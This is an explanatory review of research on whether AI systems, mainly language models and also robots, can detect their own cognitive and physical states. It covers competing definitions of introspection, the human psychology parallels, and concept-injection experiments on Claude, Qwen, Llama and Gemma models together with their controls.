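# Whether AI Systems Can Detect Their Own Cognitive and Physical State When Working with People

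## What it means for an AI system to detect its own state

An AI system detects its own state when something inside it registers a fact about its present condition and that fact affects what the system reports or does. The condition may be cognitive, such as what the system currently represents, what it is about to do, what information it has, or how uncertain its answer is. It may also be physical, such as a robot's posture, battery charge or joint wear, or a crack in its gripper. When a doctor asks a diagnostic assistant how sure it is, or a warehouse worker asks a robot whether its arm is damaged, they want a true answer about the system itself, but the system can produce a fluent answer without checking its state.

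Research has mostly treated the two kinds of state separately, using psychologists' terms (introspection, metacognition) for the cognitive kind and engineers' terms (proprioception, fault detection) for the physical kind. Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) bring them closer together in *AI Awareness*, a review of the field. They define metacognition as the ability to monitor and regulate one's own cognitive processes. They use self-awareness to cover both a grasp of the limits of one's knowledge and a sense of one's body, including interoception, the representation of inner bodily states such as hunger or pain. One of their examples is a self-driving vehicle with a subsystem that supervises its operating parameters and reports errors. They call this monitoring passive because the vehicle cannot change its main processes in response to what the subsystem finds.

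### Layers, activations, sensors and policies

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Between input and output the text passes through a stack of layers, and the numbers that the network computes at each layer are its activations. Most current models have a design known as the transformer, in which a running set of numbers for each token, the residual stream, carries results upward from layer to layer. van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook, write the rule as

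hₙ = hₙ₋₁ + Fₙ(hₙ₋₁)

where hₙ is the state of the stream after layer n and Fₙ is whatever layer n computes. Each layer adds to the stream and does not replace it, so something that an early layer has worked out can still be there when the last layers settle the next word. That makes self-report possible in principle. The later layers have the earlier results at hand. Whether they ever use those results as information about the model, as well as about the text, is the matter in dispute.

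Developers train such a network in two stages. They first train it to predict vast amounts of human writing, including many people's accounts of their own thoughts and feelings. Post-training then makes it an assistant, using examples and ratings of good behaviour. Both stages affect what a model states about itself, regardless of its activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested several generations of Anthropic's Claude models and found that some older ones tended to refuse introspective exercises. Variants of the same models that were post-trained to avoid refusals did better. A model's denial that it can introspect may therefore be as much a product of training as another model's confident claim that it can.

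A robot's sensors include encoders that measure the angle of each joint, meters for motor current and battery charge, and usually cameras. Its control policy is the rule, hand-written or learned, that turns sensor readings into motor commands. A robot uses its joint and motor sensors for proprioception, the sensing of its own position and movement. Many robots also have a self-model, a model of their own body from which they predict how a command will move it. In some newer machines, a single neural network called a vision-language-action model turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into movement. One component of a robot may have an exact reading of a failing joint while the component that talks to people has no connection to it. In robotics, proprioception still refers to the body, but the word has recently spread beyond it, and *A Sense of Proprioception in Language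 Models* (2026) applies it to systems without joints.

### Access, inference and the outside detector

*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) uses hunger to explain privileged access, meaning access to one's own state that an outside observer lacks. You know whether you are hungry without watching yourself, while other people have to work it out from your face, what you tell them or physiological measurements.

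You could also learn that you are hungry the way others do, by noticing that you have snapped at a colleague and opened the fridge twice. Or a nurse could measure your blood sugar and tell you the result, and you could repeat it to the next person who asks. In each case your statement that you are hungry is true, but a listener who hears only the statement cannot tell how you found out.

Machines have counterparts to all of these. With access, the report depends on the state through a path inside the system. With inference, the system works from its own visible output, as when a language model rereads an answer full of contradictions and concludes that it was unsure, or a robot's camera shows its arm hanging at an odd angle. With an outside detector, engineers build a separate program that reads the system's internals, and the system reports the result. For language models, the usual detector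 is a probe, a small classifier trained to recognise some property, such as the truth of a statement, in the activations. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that a probe can show that a layer contains certain information even though the model may not use it. Detecting doubt in a model's activations therefore does not show that the model could have reported the doubt unaided. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* accordingly separates self-attributed reports from the results of external decoders.

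The difference matters to users because the routes fail in different circumstances. A model that infers its state from its own output cannot warn of a mistake until the output shows some sign of trouble, and a smooth but wrong answer will mislead the model as readily as its user. An outside detector covers only the properties its builders thought of, and it requires access to the model's internals, which a customer who rents a model over the internet does not have. A model with reliable access to its own internal state would avoid the limits of both methods.

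An AI system can describe itself correctly without detecting anything. Lindsey gives the example of a model that correctly says it is a transformer because it was trained to, without inspecting its own architecture. Similarly, a robot that always reports that its battery is fine will be right on most days.

### How much must an experimenter show?

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, give the least demanding definition. They count a self-report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and a causal process links that state or mechanism to the report. One report that fails this test is an account by Google's Gemini model of how it wrote a poem about elephants. Gemini said it had read the poem aloud several times and adjusted the rhythm, which it could not have done. It was most likely imitating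 the way human writers describe their work, so the required causal link is missing.

However, the link need not stay inside the model. Comșa and Shanahan accept as introspection a case in which a model uses the style of a sentence it has just written to judge its sampling temperature, which controls how random its word choice is. They require the sentence and the judgement to come in the same response. A language model continues a conversation from the preceding text, so an engineer could give it another model's conversation and it would continue as if it had written those words itself. Over several turns, it becomes unclear whose state a report would be about.

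In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) think the causal definition is too broad. They give the example of an experimenter who takes a sleeper's temperature, wakes the person, holds up the thermometer and asks whether he or she has a fever. The right answer would meet the causal definition, but hardly anyone would call it introspection. Their own definition requires a process that informs the system about its internal states more reliably than an outsider with no inside knowledge of the case could, using the same amount of computation or less. The process may still make mistakes. They also allow for an amendment that would exclude access to trivial low-level states, such as a shortcut to the value of one artificial neuron.

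They argue mainly on practical grounds. If a model can learn about itself only in the ways an outside observer could, its self-report is no more useful than an external evaluator's report, and the evaluator is still needed. In the temperature case, they found that models judged themselves no better than other models judged them.

Whether a model has privileged access to its own state depends heavily on the third party it is compared with. Aoki and colleagues define strict privileged access relative to an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts. The model can recover the quantity in question because its internal states encode it, but the observer cannot do so reliably. Song and colleagues use the amount of computation instead, and on their wording the model would lose its privileged access if an outsider had a probe that needed little enough computation. An ability could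 then stop counting as introspection because somebody had built a better instrument, with no change in the model. That is odd for a theory of self-knowledge, though sensible for a buyer deciding whether to pay for monitoring software. The amount of evidence also matters, since an observer who can sample thousands of a model's choices can estimate preferences that a reader of one conversation could not.

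Lindsey requires a causal link and specifies the path it must take. He lists four criteria for what he calls introspective awareness.

- *Accuracy*: the description of the internal state is correct.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have produced a different description. The model that has merely learned that it is a transformer fails here.
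- *Internality*: the influence does not pass through the model's own earlier output. A model that infers from its strange previous answers that a user has manipulated it may be right, and useful, without meeting this criterion.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the report comes from an internal representation of the state, formed before or while the model puts it into words, and does not simply translate the state into language.

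Lindsey illustrates the last of these with an example. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about while stimulating neurons that push it to produce the word "love". The model may begin with "I am thinking about" and then say "love" because of the stimulation. The sentence is accurate, the state caused it, and the cause was internal, but the model need not have registered the thought before producing the word.

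Internality and the requirement set by Song and colleagues overlap but are not the same. If the prompt alone makes a model's internal state easy to guess, an outsider can name that state without looking inside the model. A correct report then gives no evidence of privileged access, even if an entirely internal process produced it.

Lindsey's experiments use concept injection, which adds a vector representing a concept to a model's activations without changing the input text. Under the best settings, his best models noticed and named the injected concept about 20 per cent of the time. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), which contrasts Comșa and Shanahan's "thin" definition of introspection with the "thicker" one of Song and colleagues, credits him with demonstrating privileged access. Lindsey does not claim to have shown metacognitive representation directly, but he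 offers indirect evidence from questions that a model cannot answer just by following an impulse to write the injected word. For example, if he asks whether the model notices an unexpected thought, the impulse to write "love" does not by itself produce a "yes".

Later papers disagree about this fourth criterion. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) takes the criteria one at a time and claims support for what it calls a functional metacognitive interpretation, because the model processes information about its state and regulates its expression before any answer appears. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) concedes that its own results do not support such an interpretation, since the reports its training produces translate the state directly and a critic could call the whole arrangement a probe.

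### Second-order representation

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) base their argument in *Can LLMs Introspect?* on that difficulty. They accept that privileged access is necessary for introspection but deny that it is sufficient. They point out that every computation in a language model works on hidden states, including the one that classifies a film review as positive, which nobody considers introspection. They therefore also require second-order representation, an internal state that is about another internal state of the same system.

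They explain the idea with an analogy to programming. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory. A reflective program, written in a language that supports this, can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on the descriptions. A transformer always uses its hidden states in the ordinary way, and the question is whether it ever also forms representations of those states and acts on them.

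Accurate reports cannot settle whether a system detects its own state. Suppose a rule prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of a hidden state passes a threshold. If tampering reliably makes the state larger, the rule will reliably report tampering, and its record could match that of a system that does monitor itself. Singh and colleagues compare such a rule to a bimetallic strip, which bends with heat. The strip's shape varies with temperature, but describing it as representing temperature adds little unless a larger system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

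Their point also bears on a model that is asked to predict a property of its own answer, such as whether it begins with a vowel. The model could silently compute the answer and then check it. An outsider may be unable to do this, so the model has privileged access. But it has only run its ordinary process early, and no part of that process represents the process itself.

The paper names several properties that would be better evidence. A representation of "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. Experimenters should also be able to separate it from the cue that triggers it, by making a hidden state large without tampering and by tampering without making the hidden state large. Second-order representation is the most demanding of the standards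 and also the hardest to apply. The paper acknowledges that it has no criterion that would test for it directly, in part because philosophers disagree about what makes any state a representation of another.

All of these standards come from work on language models, and a robot's battery gauge is a useful check on them. The charge causes the reading, and the reading causes the warning, so the gauge meets the light causal definition. It fails Song and colleagues' standard if a technician can plug in a cable and get the same number with the same effort. By Singh and colleagues' argument, a low-charge alarm is the kind of threshold rule that isn't evidence of self-monitoring. A dependable threshold is still enough for someone who needs the robot to finish a shift. The stricter standards start to matter for states that have no built-in gauge, such as a plan, a motive, a doubt or an unfamiliar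 kind of fault, because the person working with the system then has to decide whether what it says is evidence of anything.

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence closely matches how often it is right. That confidence may still come from general experience with hard questions rather than from any access to its own processing.

### The human comparison

These arguments repeat an older one about people. On what Comșa and Shanahan call the orthodox account, introspection is immediate, meaning that it depends on nothing outside the mind, whereas sight depends on the external world and even proprioception depends on the body. The philosopher Peter Carruthers holds the rival, inferential view. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, people come to know their own states indirectly, by the same inference they use to attribute states to others. Another philosopher, Alex Byrne, describes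 a different indirect procedure, in which a person answers "do I believe this?" by considering whether it is true.

The choice of standard for machines depends partly on how people know their own minds. Comșa and Shanahan say that their definition follows inferential accounts of self-knowledge. If Carruthers is right about people, a model that draws a conclusion from reading its own output is doing the same general kind of thing as a person. Singh and colleagues reply that the inferential standard is easier to meet and is not what makes claims of introspective awareness in machines interesting. Their target is the claim that a model has a dedicated capacity to inspect its hidden states.

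The best-known evidence for scepticism about human introspection comes from psychology. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher-order cognitive processes. Participants sometimes did not know that a stimulus had affected their response, or even that it existed. In one of the studies, recounted in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, experimenters asked passers-by to judge articles of clothing laid out in a row in randomised positions. People heavily over-chose the rightmost article. When asked why, they gave other reasons and none mentioned position. When the experimenters raised it directly, virtually all denied that it could have had an effect.

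Researchers disagree about how far this result reaches. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the legacy of Nisbett and Wilson's paper mixed, because it was perhaps the most cited article in recent consciousness research but no experimental programme had carried it on. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) returns to the clothing study, known as the stocking case, and argues that readers who take it as proof against introspection are mistaken about the proper targets of introspection. This argument has some merit, since a shopper can be wrong about why she prefers the stockings on the right and still be correct that she prefers them. Nisbett and Wilson's conclusion concerns processes, and it does not show that people are wrong about whether they are hungry.

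The same distinction applies to machines. A user who asks a model why it recommended a drug is asking about a process, and people are bad at answering that kind of question about themselves. If the user instead asks the model how uncertain it is about the recommendation, the question is about a state. Answering one of these questions well doesn't mean the model can answer the other well.

The experimenters in the stocking study randomised the positions, so they had evidence about what influenced people's choices that did not depend on what people told them. Concept injection gives researchers comparable evidence about a language model, independent of what the model reports. Animals posed a different problem because they make no verbal reports. Singh and colleagues recall that Carruthers and others could explain apparent signs of uncertainty monitoring in animals without any second-order thought,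 and that progress required both behavioural and neural evidence. Language models are easier to study in this respect because anyone who has the model's weights can record every activation.

### Detection is not experience

Comșa and Shanahan distinguish two aspects of human introspection, the felt character of the states a person finds and the cognitive steps by which the person arrives at a report. They claim only that the second has a counterpart in language models, and Lindsey likewise declines to address whether AI systems have subjective experience. The distinction matters because people usually feel something when they introspect, which makes it easy to interpret a machine's report of its state as a report of experience.

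There are good reasons to separate detecting a state from experiencing it. The threshold rule that flags altered activations detects a state, but few people would suppose that it feels anything. Humans also take in information without consciously experiencing it, as in the research on implicit learning that Li and colleagues cite. Experience does not seem to require this sort of detection either. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that most animals do poorly on tests of metacognition but are plausibly capable of pleasure and suffering.

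A model's statements about its feelings are very weak evidence of its actual state. Its training text is full of human descriptions of inner life, and the same model can play a character who claims to be conscious or one who denies it. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the gaming problem, in which the usual signs of a mind are so common in the training data that they no longer indicate one in a model.

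Higher-order theories of consciousness would give detection more weight. They hold that a mental state becomes conscious when a metacognitive mechanism monitors it, so anyone who accepts such a theory would count proof of second-order representation in a model as some evidence of consciousness. Patrick Butlin and colleagues included such representation among several indicators of consciousness in a 2023 assessment, which van Duijn and colleagues summarise. They adopted the working hypothesis that the right computations are enough for consciousness, whatever carries them out. They judged that no system of the time was a strong candidate, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that met many of the indicators. In the same year, David Chalmers put the chance that language models at the time were conscious below ten per cent, and gave considerably higher odds for extended successors.

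Anil Seth rejects the working hypothesis. His view, biological naturalism, ties consciousness to the regulation of a living body that has to keep itself alive. A machine takes no part in that regulation, however well it predicts or monitors itself. Van Duijn and colleagues note that the two camps disagree about what consciousness is, not about the facts of language models. A model that correctly reported every change to its activations would therefore give Seth no reason to change his view.

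## Changing a language model's internal state and asking whether it notices

Concept injection lets an experimenter set a model's internal state by adding a concept to its activations, then check the model's report against that state. Altered and unaltered trials differ only in the added concept and the randomness of sampling, so any systematic difference in the answers must come from the change to the activations.

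### How an injection trial works

Lindsey made most of his concept vectors from a list of 50 random words, among them "dust", "poetry" and "secrecy". For each word he gave the model a prompt such as "Tell me about dust" and recorded the activations at one layer, on the last token before the reply. He then subtracted the average of the activations that other words produced in the same place:

v = a(dust) − average of a(other words)

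The prompts differ only in the word, so whatever they have in common cancels out and the remainder represents "dust". For a few demonstrations, he instead used a contrasting pair of prompts, such as a text in capital letters and a control text.

The second step adds the vector to the residual stream while the model processes a different prompt:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the state of the stream at the chosen layer and α is the strength of the injection. Lindsey began adding the vector just before the words "Trial 1" in his prompt and continued through the model's reply. The model usually reports nothing when α is low, but when α is too high the concept dominates the reply, as when a model injected with "vegetables" answered that fruits and vegetables were good for it. At still higher values, the output is garbled. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best in Claude Opus 4.1, at a layer about two thirds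 of the way through the network.

The prompt tells the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and that half of the trials are controls. After a fixed "Ok" from the model, the researcher asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the replies. A reply counts as a success if it is coherent, claims to detect a thought before mentioning the injected concept, and names that concept correctly.

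That last condition applies Lindsey's internality criterion, so a report doesn't count if the model inferred the injection from its own words. In one trial, Opus 4.1 first wrote that it noticed nothing, then that its mental state felt like its "typical amphitheaters". It broke off, and only then reported an injected thought about amphitheaters.

A model that always answered "yes" would catch every injection, so unaltered trials are needed to measure the false positive rate. In 100 unaltered trials, none of the Claude models that Anthropic had released to the public reported an injected thought, though the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 3 per cent. Some variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals did raise false alarms. So did most of the base models, which had not gone through post-training, and none of the base models named injected concepts more often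 than it raised false alarms.

### What the Claude models reported

Lindsey's success rate of about 20 per cent comes from Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 at the best layer and injection strength. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". In one failed trial, with "ocean" injected, the model denied any injected thought but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had clearly reached the output without the model reporting it.

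Lindsey considered a less interesting explanation of the successes. Injecting a concept might make the model more likely to write the word, and claiming a detection would be the easiest way to do so. He therefore told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so that it could write the word without claiming a detection. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

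The ability depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injection raised the share of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested the injected concept. A user who asks an assistant such a general question would therefore learn very little from a "yes". Many successful replies also contained details that nobody can check, such as a claim that the thought felt intrusive, and Lindsey warns that models may have invented them.

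In a second experiment, Lindsey tested whether injected concepts simply make the model misread its input. He gave the model a sentence, injected an unrelated word such as "bread" over the sentence's tokens, and then asked the model either to say which word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. All the models did both tasks well above chance, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best, so the injection had evidently not overwritten the text. The Opus models did substantially worse without the phrase "Answer immediately" in the prompt. Lindsey treats the result as proof that the ability exists, but not as a measure of how general it is.

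In a third experiment, Lindsey used prefilling, in which a developer writes the start of the model's reply. He asked for the word that came to mind on reading a sentence, prefilled an unrelated word as the reply, and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually called it an accident. He then injected the concept of the prefilled word into the activations on the earlier sentence, before the reply. With this change, Opus 4.1 called the word an accident much less often. In one example it confidently explained why the word had occurred to it. In another it began an explanation, then called it bizarre and withdrew it.

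Injecting a different concept did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting the right concept after the forced word. The model must therefore have judged whether it meant the word by using what it had computed while reading the sentence, rather than the text alone. It may not have stored an intention, since Lindsey points out that the model could be using representations anywhere between the raw input and a finished plan. Injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network. Injecting at the layer that had been best for noticing thoughts had no effect here, so the two results are unlikely to come from a single introspective ability. The model's reliance on its internal state was real, but it led the model to accept a word it had never chosen and to give a reason for it.

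The last experiment tested whether models could control their own internal state. Lindsey told models to copy a sentence while thinking about a concept, such as aquariums, or while not thinking about it, and measured how closely their activations aligned with the vector for that concept. The concept was stronger in every model when the instruction was to think about it, but in most models it stayed above the baseline even when the instruction was not to. Promising a reward for thinking about the concept worked about as well as a direct order. In the newer models, the concept had faded by the final layer, so it could be present without making the model more likely to write it. Lindsey accepts that this form of control may not require any introspective awareness.

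### Noticing a change without knowing what it is

The Claude models are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot inject anything into them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald repeated the first experiment on two of the largest models with public weights, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using a longer list of 821 concepts. They report detection in up to 53.9 per cent of trials for Qwen and 31.7 per cent for Llama, depending on the layer. Neither model raised a false alarm, but there were only 30 unaltered trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, so their actual false-alarm rates could still be several per cent.

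The models named the right concept much less often, Qwen in at most 13.9 per cent of trials and Llama in at most 12.9 per cent. Lindsey's 20 per cent should be compared with these figures, because he counted only trials in which the model both noticed and named the concept. The comparison is still rough, because Lederman and Mahowald excluded incoherent replies from their totals and told their grading model to be very lenient about what counted as the right concept.

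When Qwen named a wrong concept, it named "apple" 74.8 per cent of the time. "Apple" was also Llama's most frequent wrong guess, at 21.3 per cent. Qwen's other wrong guesses tended to be concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect near misses, such as "river" for "ocean". The guesses instead look like those of a model that has to name a concept but has no information about which one was injected.

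Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is. In their view, a model names the injected thought correctly because the vector steers its word choice, not because it inspects the thought. They tested this in three more ways.

- They replaced the model's initial "Ok" with the concept word itself, for example "Bread." This hint raised correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points in Qwen and detection by at most 11.4. In trials without injection it produced no false alarms.
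- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, so that nothing pushed the model while it was writing. Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but at the middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.
- They measured how far into the reply a guess appeared. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones came later, after about 43 words on average for injections at layer 35.

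These results make a good case that detecting a change and naming it depend on different processes. The direction of a change still affects whether a model detects it, even if the model cannot identify what that direction means. In Lindsey's experiments, random vectors had to be much larger than concept vectors before Opus 4.1 detected them, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

Lederman and Mahowald compare their result to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection. A signal that something is odd comes first, followed by a plausible story about what it is. For a person working with such a model, its report that something is wrong would deserve more weight than its explanation of what is wrong.

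### Information that stays below the surface

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) argue in *Latent Introspection* that content does survive. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a much smaller model, and changed the timing of the injection. A transformer does not reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. It stores intermediate results for each earlier token in the key-value cache and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept while the model processed a first exchange whose wording they had fixed in advance, then removed the vector and asked about it in the next turn. The model could not find the concept in its own words or respond to an ongoing disturbance, because the only trace was in the cache.

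They measured the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word. With a plain question, the injection raised this probability only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. They then added a document that explained how stored results carry information forward in a transformer and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the same injection raised the probability from 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. This is an average probability, while Lindsey's 20 per cent is a share of trials, so the higher figure does not show that the small Qwen model is better at introspection.

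For identification they gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts in shuffled order and had it answer with a number. They scored the answers by mutual information, which measures in bits how much one quantity tells about another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

X is the concept the researchers injected, and Y is the concept the model chose. The value is zero if the choices are unrelated to the injections and log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, if every choice is right. One bit halves a list of equally likely candidates. The value was 0.61 bits with the plain question and 1.05 bits with the informative document. The best of 24 combinations of question and document gave 1.66 bits. With that combination, the model identified "programming" almost every time but never identified "cats" or "bread".

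This result does not necessarily contradict Lederman and Mahowald, because the two groups set different tasks, and picking from nine options is easier than naming a concept freely. The 1.66 bits also come from layer 62 of the network's 64, read with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's state into word probabilities as though it were the last layer. The signal fades in the final layers, before the model writes anything, so the researchers recovered, in part, information inside the model that it did not report. Lederman and Mahowald object that such readings show only that the effects of the injection persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. They add that the mutual information was highest in a condition where detection was no better than chance, which fits the view that a model can carry information about an injected concept without detecting the injection.

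Both groups did find that the models' outputs understate what happens inside them. In trials where the large Qwen and Llama models denied an injection, Lederman and Mahowald found that the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in unaltered trials. Models may never report some other internal states. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes an injected pain state that changed a model's behaviour. The researchers could decode the state at the point where the answer formed, and they could train the model to name it without error. Without such training, reports of the state exceeded those in matched controls in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

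All of this evidence depends on how the prompt is worded, which weakens it. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 84 per cent. It was highest when meaningless filler text preceded a vague question about whether any concept seemed especially prominent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that a model could answer that question from the concept's ordinary influence on its processing. The informative document that improved the Qwen model's accuracy reduced Llama 3.3 70B's from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. The ability may still be real, but a success or failure under one prompt is weak evidence of whether a model has it.

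### A general shift towards "yes"

Unaltered trials can show that a model says "yes" too readily in general, but not that the injection itself makes it say "yes" more readily. If adding any vector makes the model more likely to answer "yes", detections will rise on injected trials while the false positive rate stays at zero.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injections pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards "YES" whether it was asked about injected thoughts or unrelated facts. They compared the model's logits, its scores for "YES" and "NO" before conversion to probabilities. Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. They counted a detection whenever an injection narrowed that lead, and by this measure the model detected strong injections at the bottom layer 97.3 per cent of the time. They then injected the same vectors while asking factual questions, such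 as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the bottom layer and the greatest strength, the shift towards "YES" was 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and 3.22 for the factual questions. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.999. The shift of 3.19 was also smaller than the original lead, so on average the model would still have answered "NO" when asked about injected thoughts.

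The finding rules out yes-or-no detection in this small model, but it does not transfer directly to the larger ones, because researchers ran the same kind of control on those models. Lindsey injected his vectors during unrelated questions to which Opus 4.1 normally answers "no" and saw no increase in "yes" answers. Lederman and Mahowald asked 20 such questions in 15,000 injected trials per model and found little general bias. One exception was that Qwen's answer changed to "yes" in 22.7 per cent of injected trials when it was asked whether it had a special interest in fruits, which resembles its tendency to favour apples.

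Lindsey's requirement that the model name the right concept is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because the injection could tilt the model towards "yes" and then supply the word through ordinary steering. The detection step therefore matters most. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports the argument that detection is the best existing test for ruling out answers produced this way, since a vector for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected.

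A bias can also be specific to a type of question, and Lederman and Mahowald's stricter controls found evidence of this. They kept the experiment's framing, including its talk of researchers and control trials, but showed Qwen a conversation with another model and asked whether that model had an injected thought. Qwen had no evidence either way. Yet when Qwen itself was under injection, at many layers it said "yes" about the other model as often as about itself, so its detection reports at those layers are weak evidence. At one setting, it also affirmed in 29 per cent of trials that it could feel hands, and in 16.3 per cent that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At some layers, including the one where detection peaked, Qwen reported its own injected thoughts more often than it said "yes" to any of these control questions. The effect survives there, but the headline rate of 53.9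 per cent clearly includes some suggestibility.

The other way to avoid the problem is to ask a question that the model cannot answer with "yes". Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which one. The model chose correctly up to 88 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by chance. When they made injections of different strengths into two sentences, it picked the stronger one up to 83 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) recommends such localisation tasks because they reduce the confounds of yes-or-no detection.

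So even an 8-billion-parameter model can use information about a disturbance in its activations, but it did so only for injections in the first few layers. From about the tenth layer onwards, its accuracy was at chance. Adding a vector in the first few layers has much the same effect as changing the input. The model may therefore have picked out the affected sentence as it would one containing a strange word, which requires no knowledge of its own processing.

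### When the prompt does the pushing

Singh and colleagues tested that suspicion. In Lindsey's design, each trial is either normal or injected, so the statements "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, and no score can show which of them the model's reports track. Singh and colleagues added a third condition, called "gaslight", in which the prompt opens with lines that push the model towards a concept, for example by telling it that it is obsessed with sushi and that everything relates to sushi. The experimenters do not alter the activations directly in this condition.

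They ran the experiment on five models with public weights. For three of them, the table gives the percentage of trials in which the model reported an injected thought when the only choices were an injected thought or none.

| Model | Unaltered | Concept injected | Concept urged by the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

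Gemma reproduces Lindsey's pattern in the first two columns, detecting some injections and giving no false alarms. But it reports an injection more than four times as often when only the prompt steers it as when there is a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B also reproduce his pattern and label prompt-only trials as injections.

The models may have answered "injected" in these trials because it was the closest option they had. The prompt had described an injection as putting a thought about a concept "into your mind", and a text that tells a model to be obsessed with sushi arguably does that. Singh and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompt manipulation as a third choice, and told the models that all three kinds of trial would occur. The models still did not reliably distinguish the two interventions. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B labelled real injections as injections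 40.2 per cent of the time and as prompt manipulation 37.6 per cent of the time. It labelled prompt-only trials as injections 17.3 per cent of the time and as prompt manipulation 27.7 per cent of the time, and reported neither in the remaining 55 per cent.

Llama distinguished slightly between real injections and prompt-only cases. When it reported some kind of intervention, it chose "injection" in 52 per cent of the real cases and 38 per cent of the prompt-only cases. This gap is small compared with the variation between concepts, and no user could rely on it.

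It is surprising that the models failed on the prompt-only trials, because the urging was there in plain text. Part of the failure may therefore come from difficulty following a complicated task, rather than from limits on what the models can sense. The depth of the injections is another reason for caution. The models mostly scored best with injections between layers 2 and 8, where an injection resembles a change to the input anyway, whereas Lindsey's best layer was two thirds of the way through the model. Singh and colleagues searched deeper layers and found nothing better, but they could not test the Claude models.

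Evidence from a sympathetic source supports the same conclusion. In some conditions, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues told their model that they had retrained its weights when they had injected a concept. The model did about as well as when they described the intervention correctly, which suggests that it could not identify the kind of intervention.

### Is noticing an anomaly already a form of access?

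Even granting all of this, one can still argue that the models detect something about their own state. An observer who saw only the text could not tell an injected trial from an unaltered one, but in the better-controlled cases the model can do so some of the time, so its report must carry information from inside the model. The report need not be specific to count. Someone who feels dizzy without knowing whether the cause is wine or standing up too fast has still noticed something about their own condition. Lindsey allows for this when he says that the internal recognition may represent only one property of the injected thought, such as its being unusual in the context.

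Singh and colleagues accept that the injection design satisfies privileged access by construction. They don't treat recognising the source of a disturbance as the mark of introspection, because a real monitor might represent its states without identifying their source, and a cruder mechanism might learn to recognise the signature of an injection. Passing their three-way test would not show that a model has second-order representations. They also argue that present results don't show a model monitoring its hidden states, because a general sensitivity to irregularity would produce the same answers.

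The reply rebuts the claim that the reports are empty, but only for models and layers where the controls for a "yes" bias hold up. It does not support the stronger claim that a model inspects its states and describes them. Correct names mostly seem to come from steering, which counts against that claim, and the evidence about sources counts against it for the open-weight models that Singh and colleagues tested. It is still unknown whether Claude Opus 4.1 or a more recent model would pass a three-way test, but Anthropic could find out quickly.

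Better statistics will settle part of the dispute. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) builds on Lindsey's protocol, takes both objections into account, and tests its method on a model trained to detect steering. It reports a sensitivity, d′, of 5.15 for that model on concepts outside its training. This index is the distance between the responses to altered and unaltered trials, measured in units of their spread, and a value of 5 means almost no overlap. The method can therefore detect the ability where it exists, so low scores from models without that training are harder to blame on the method.

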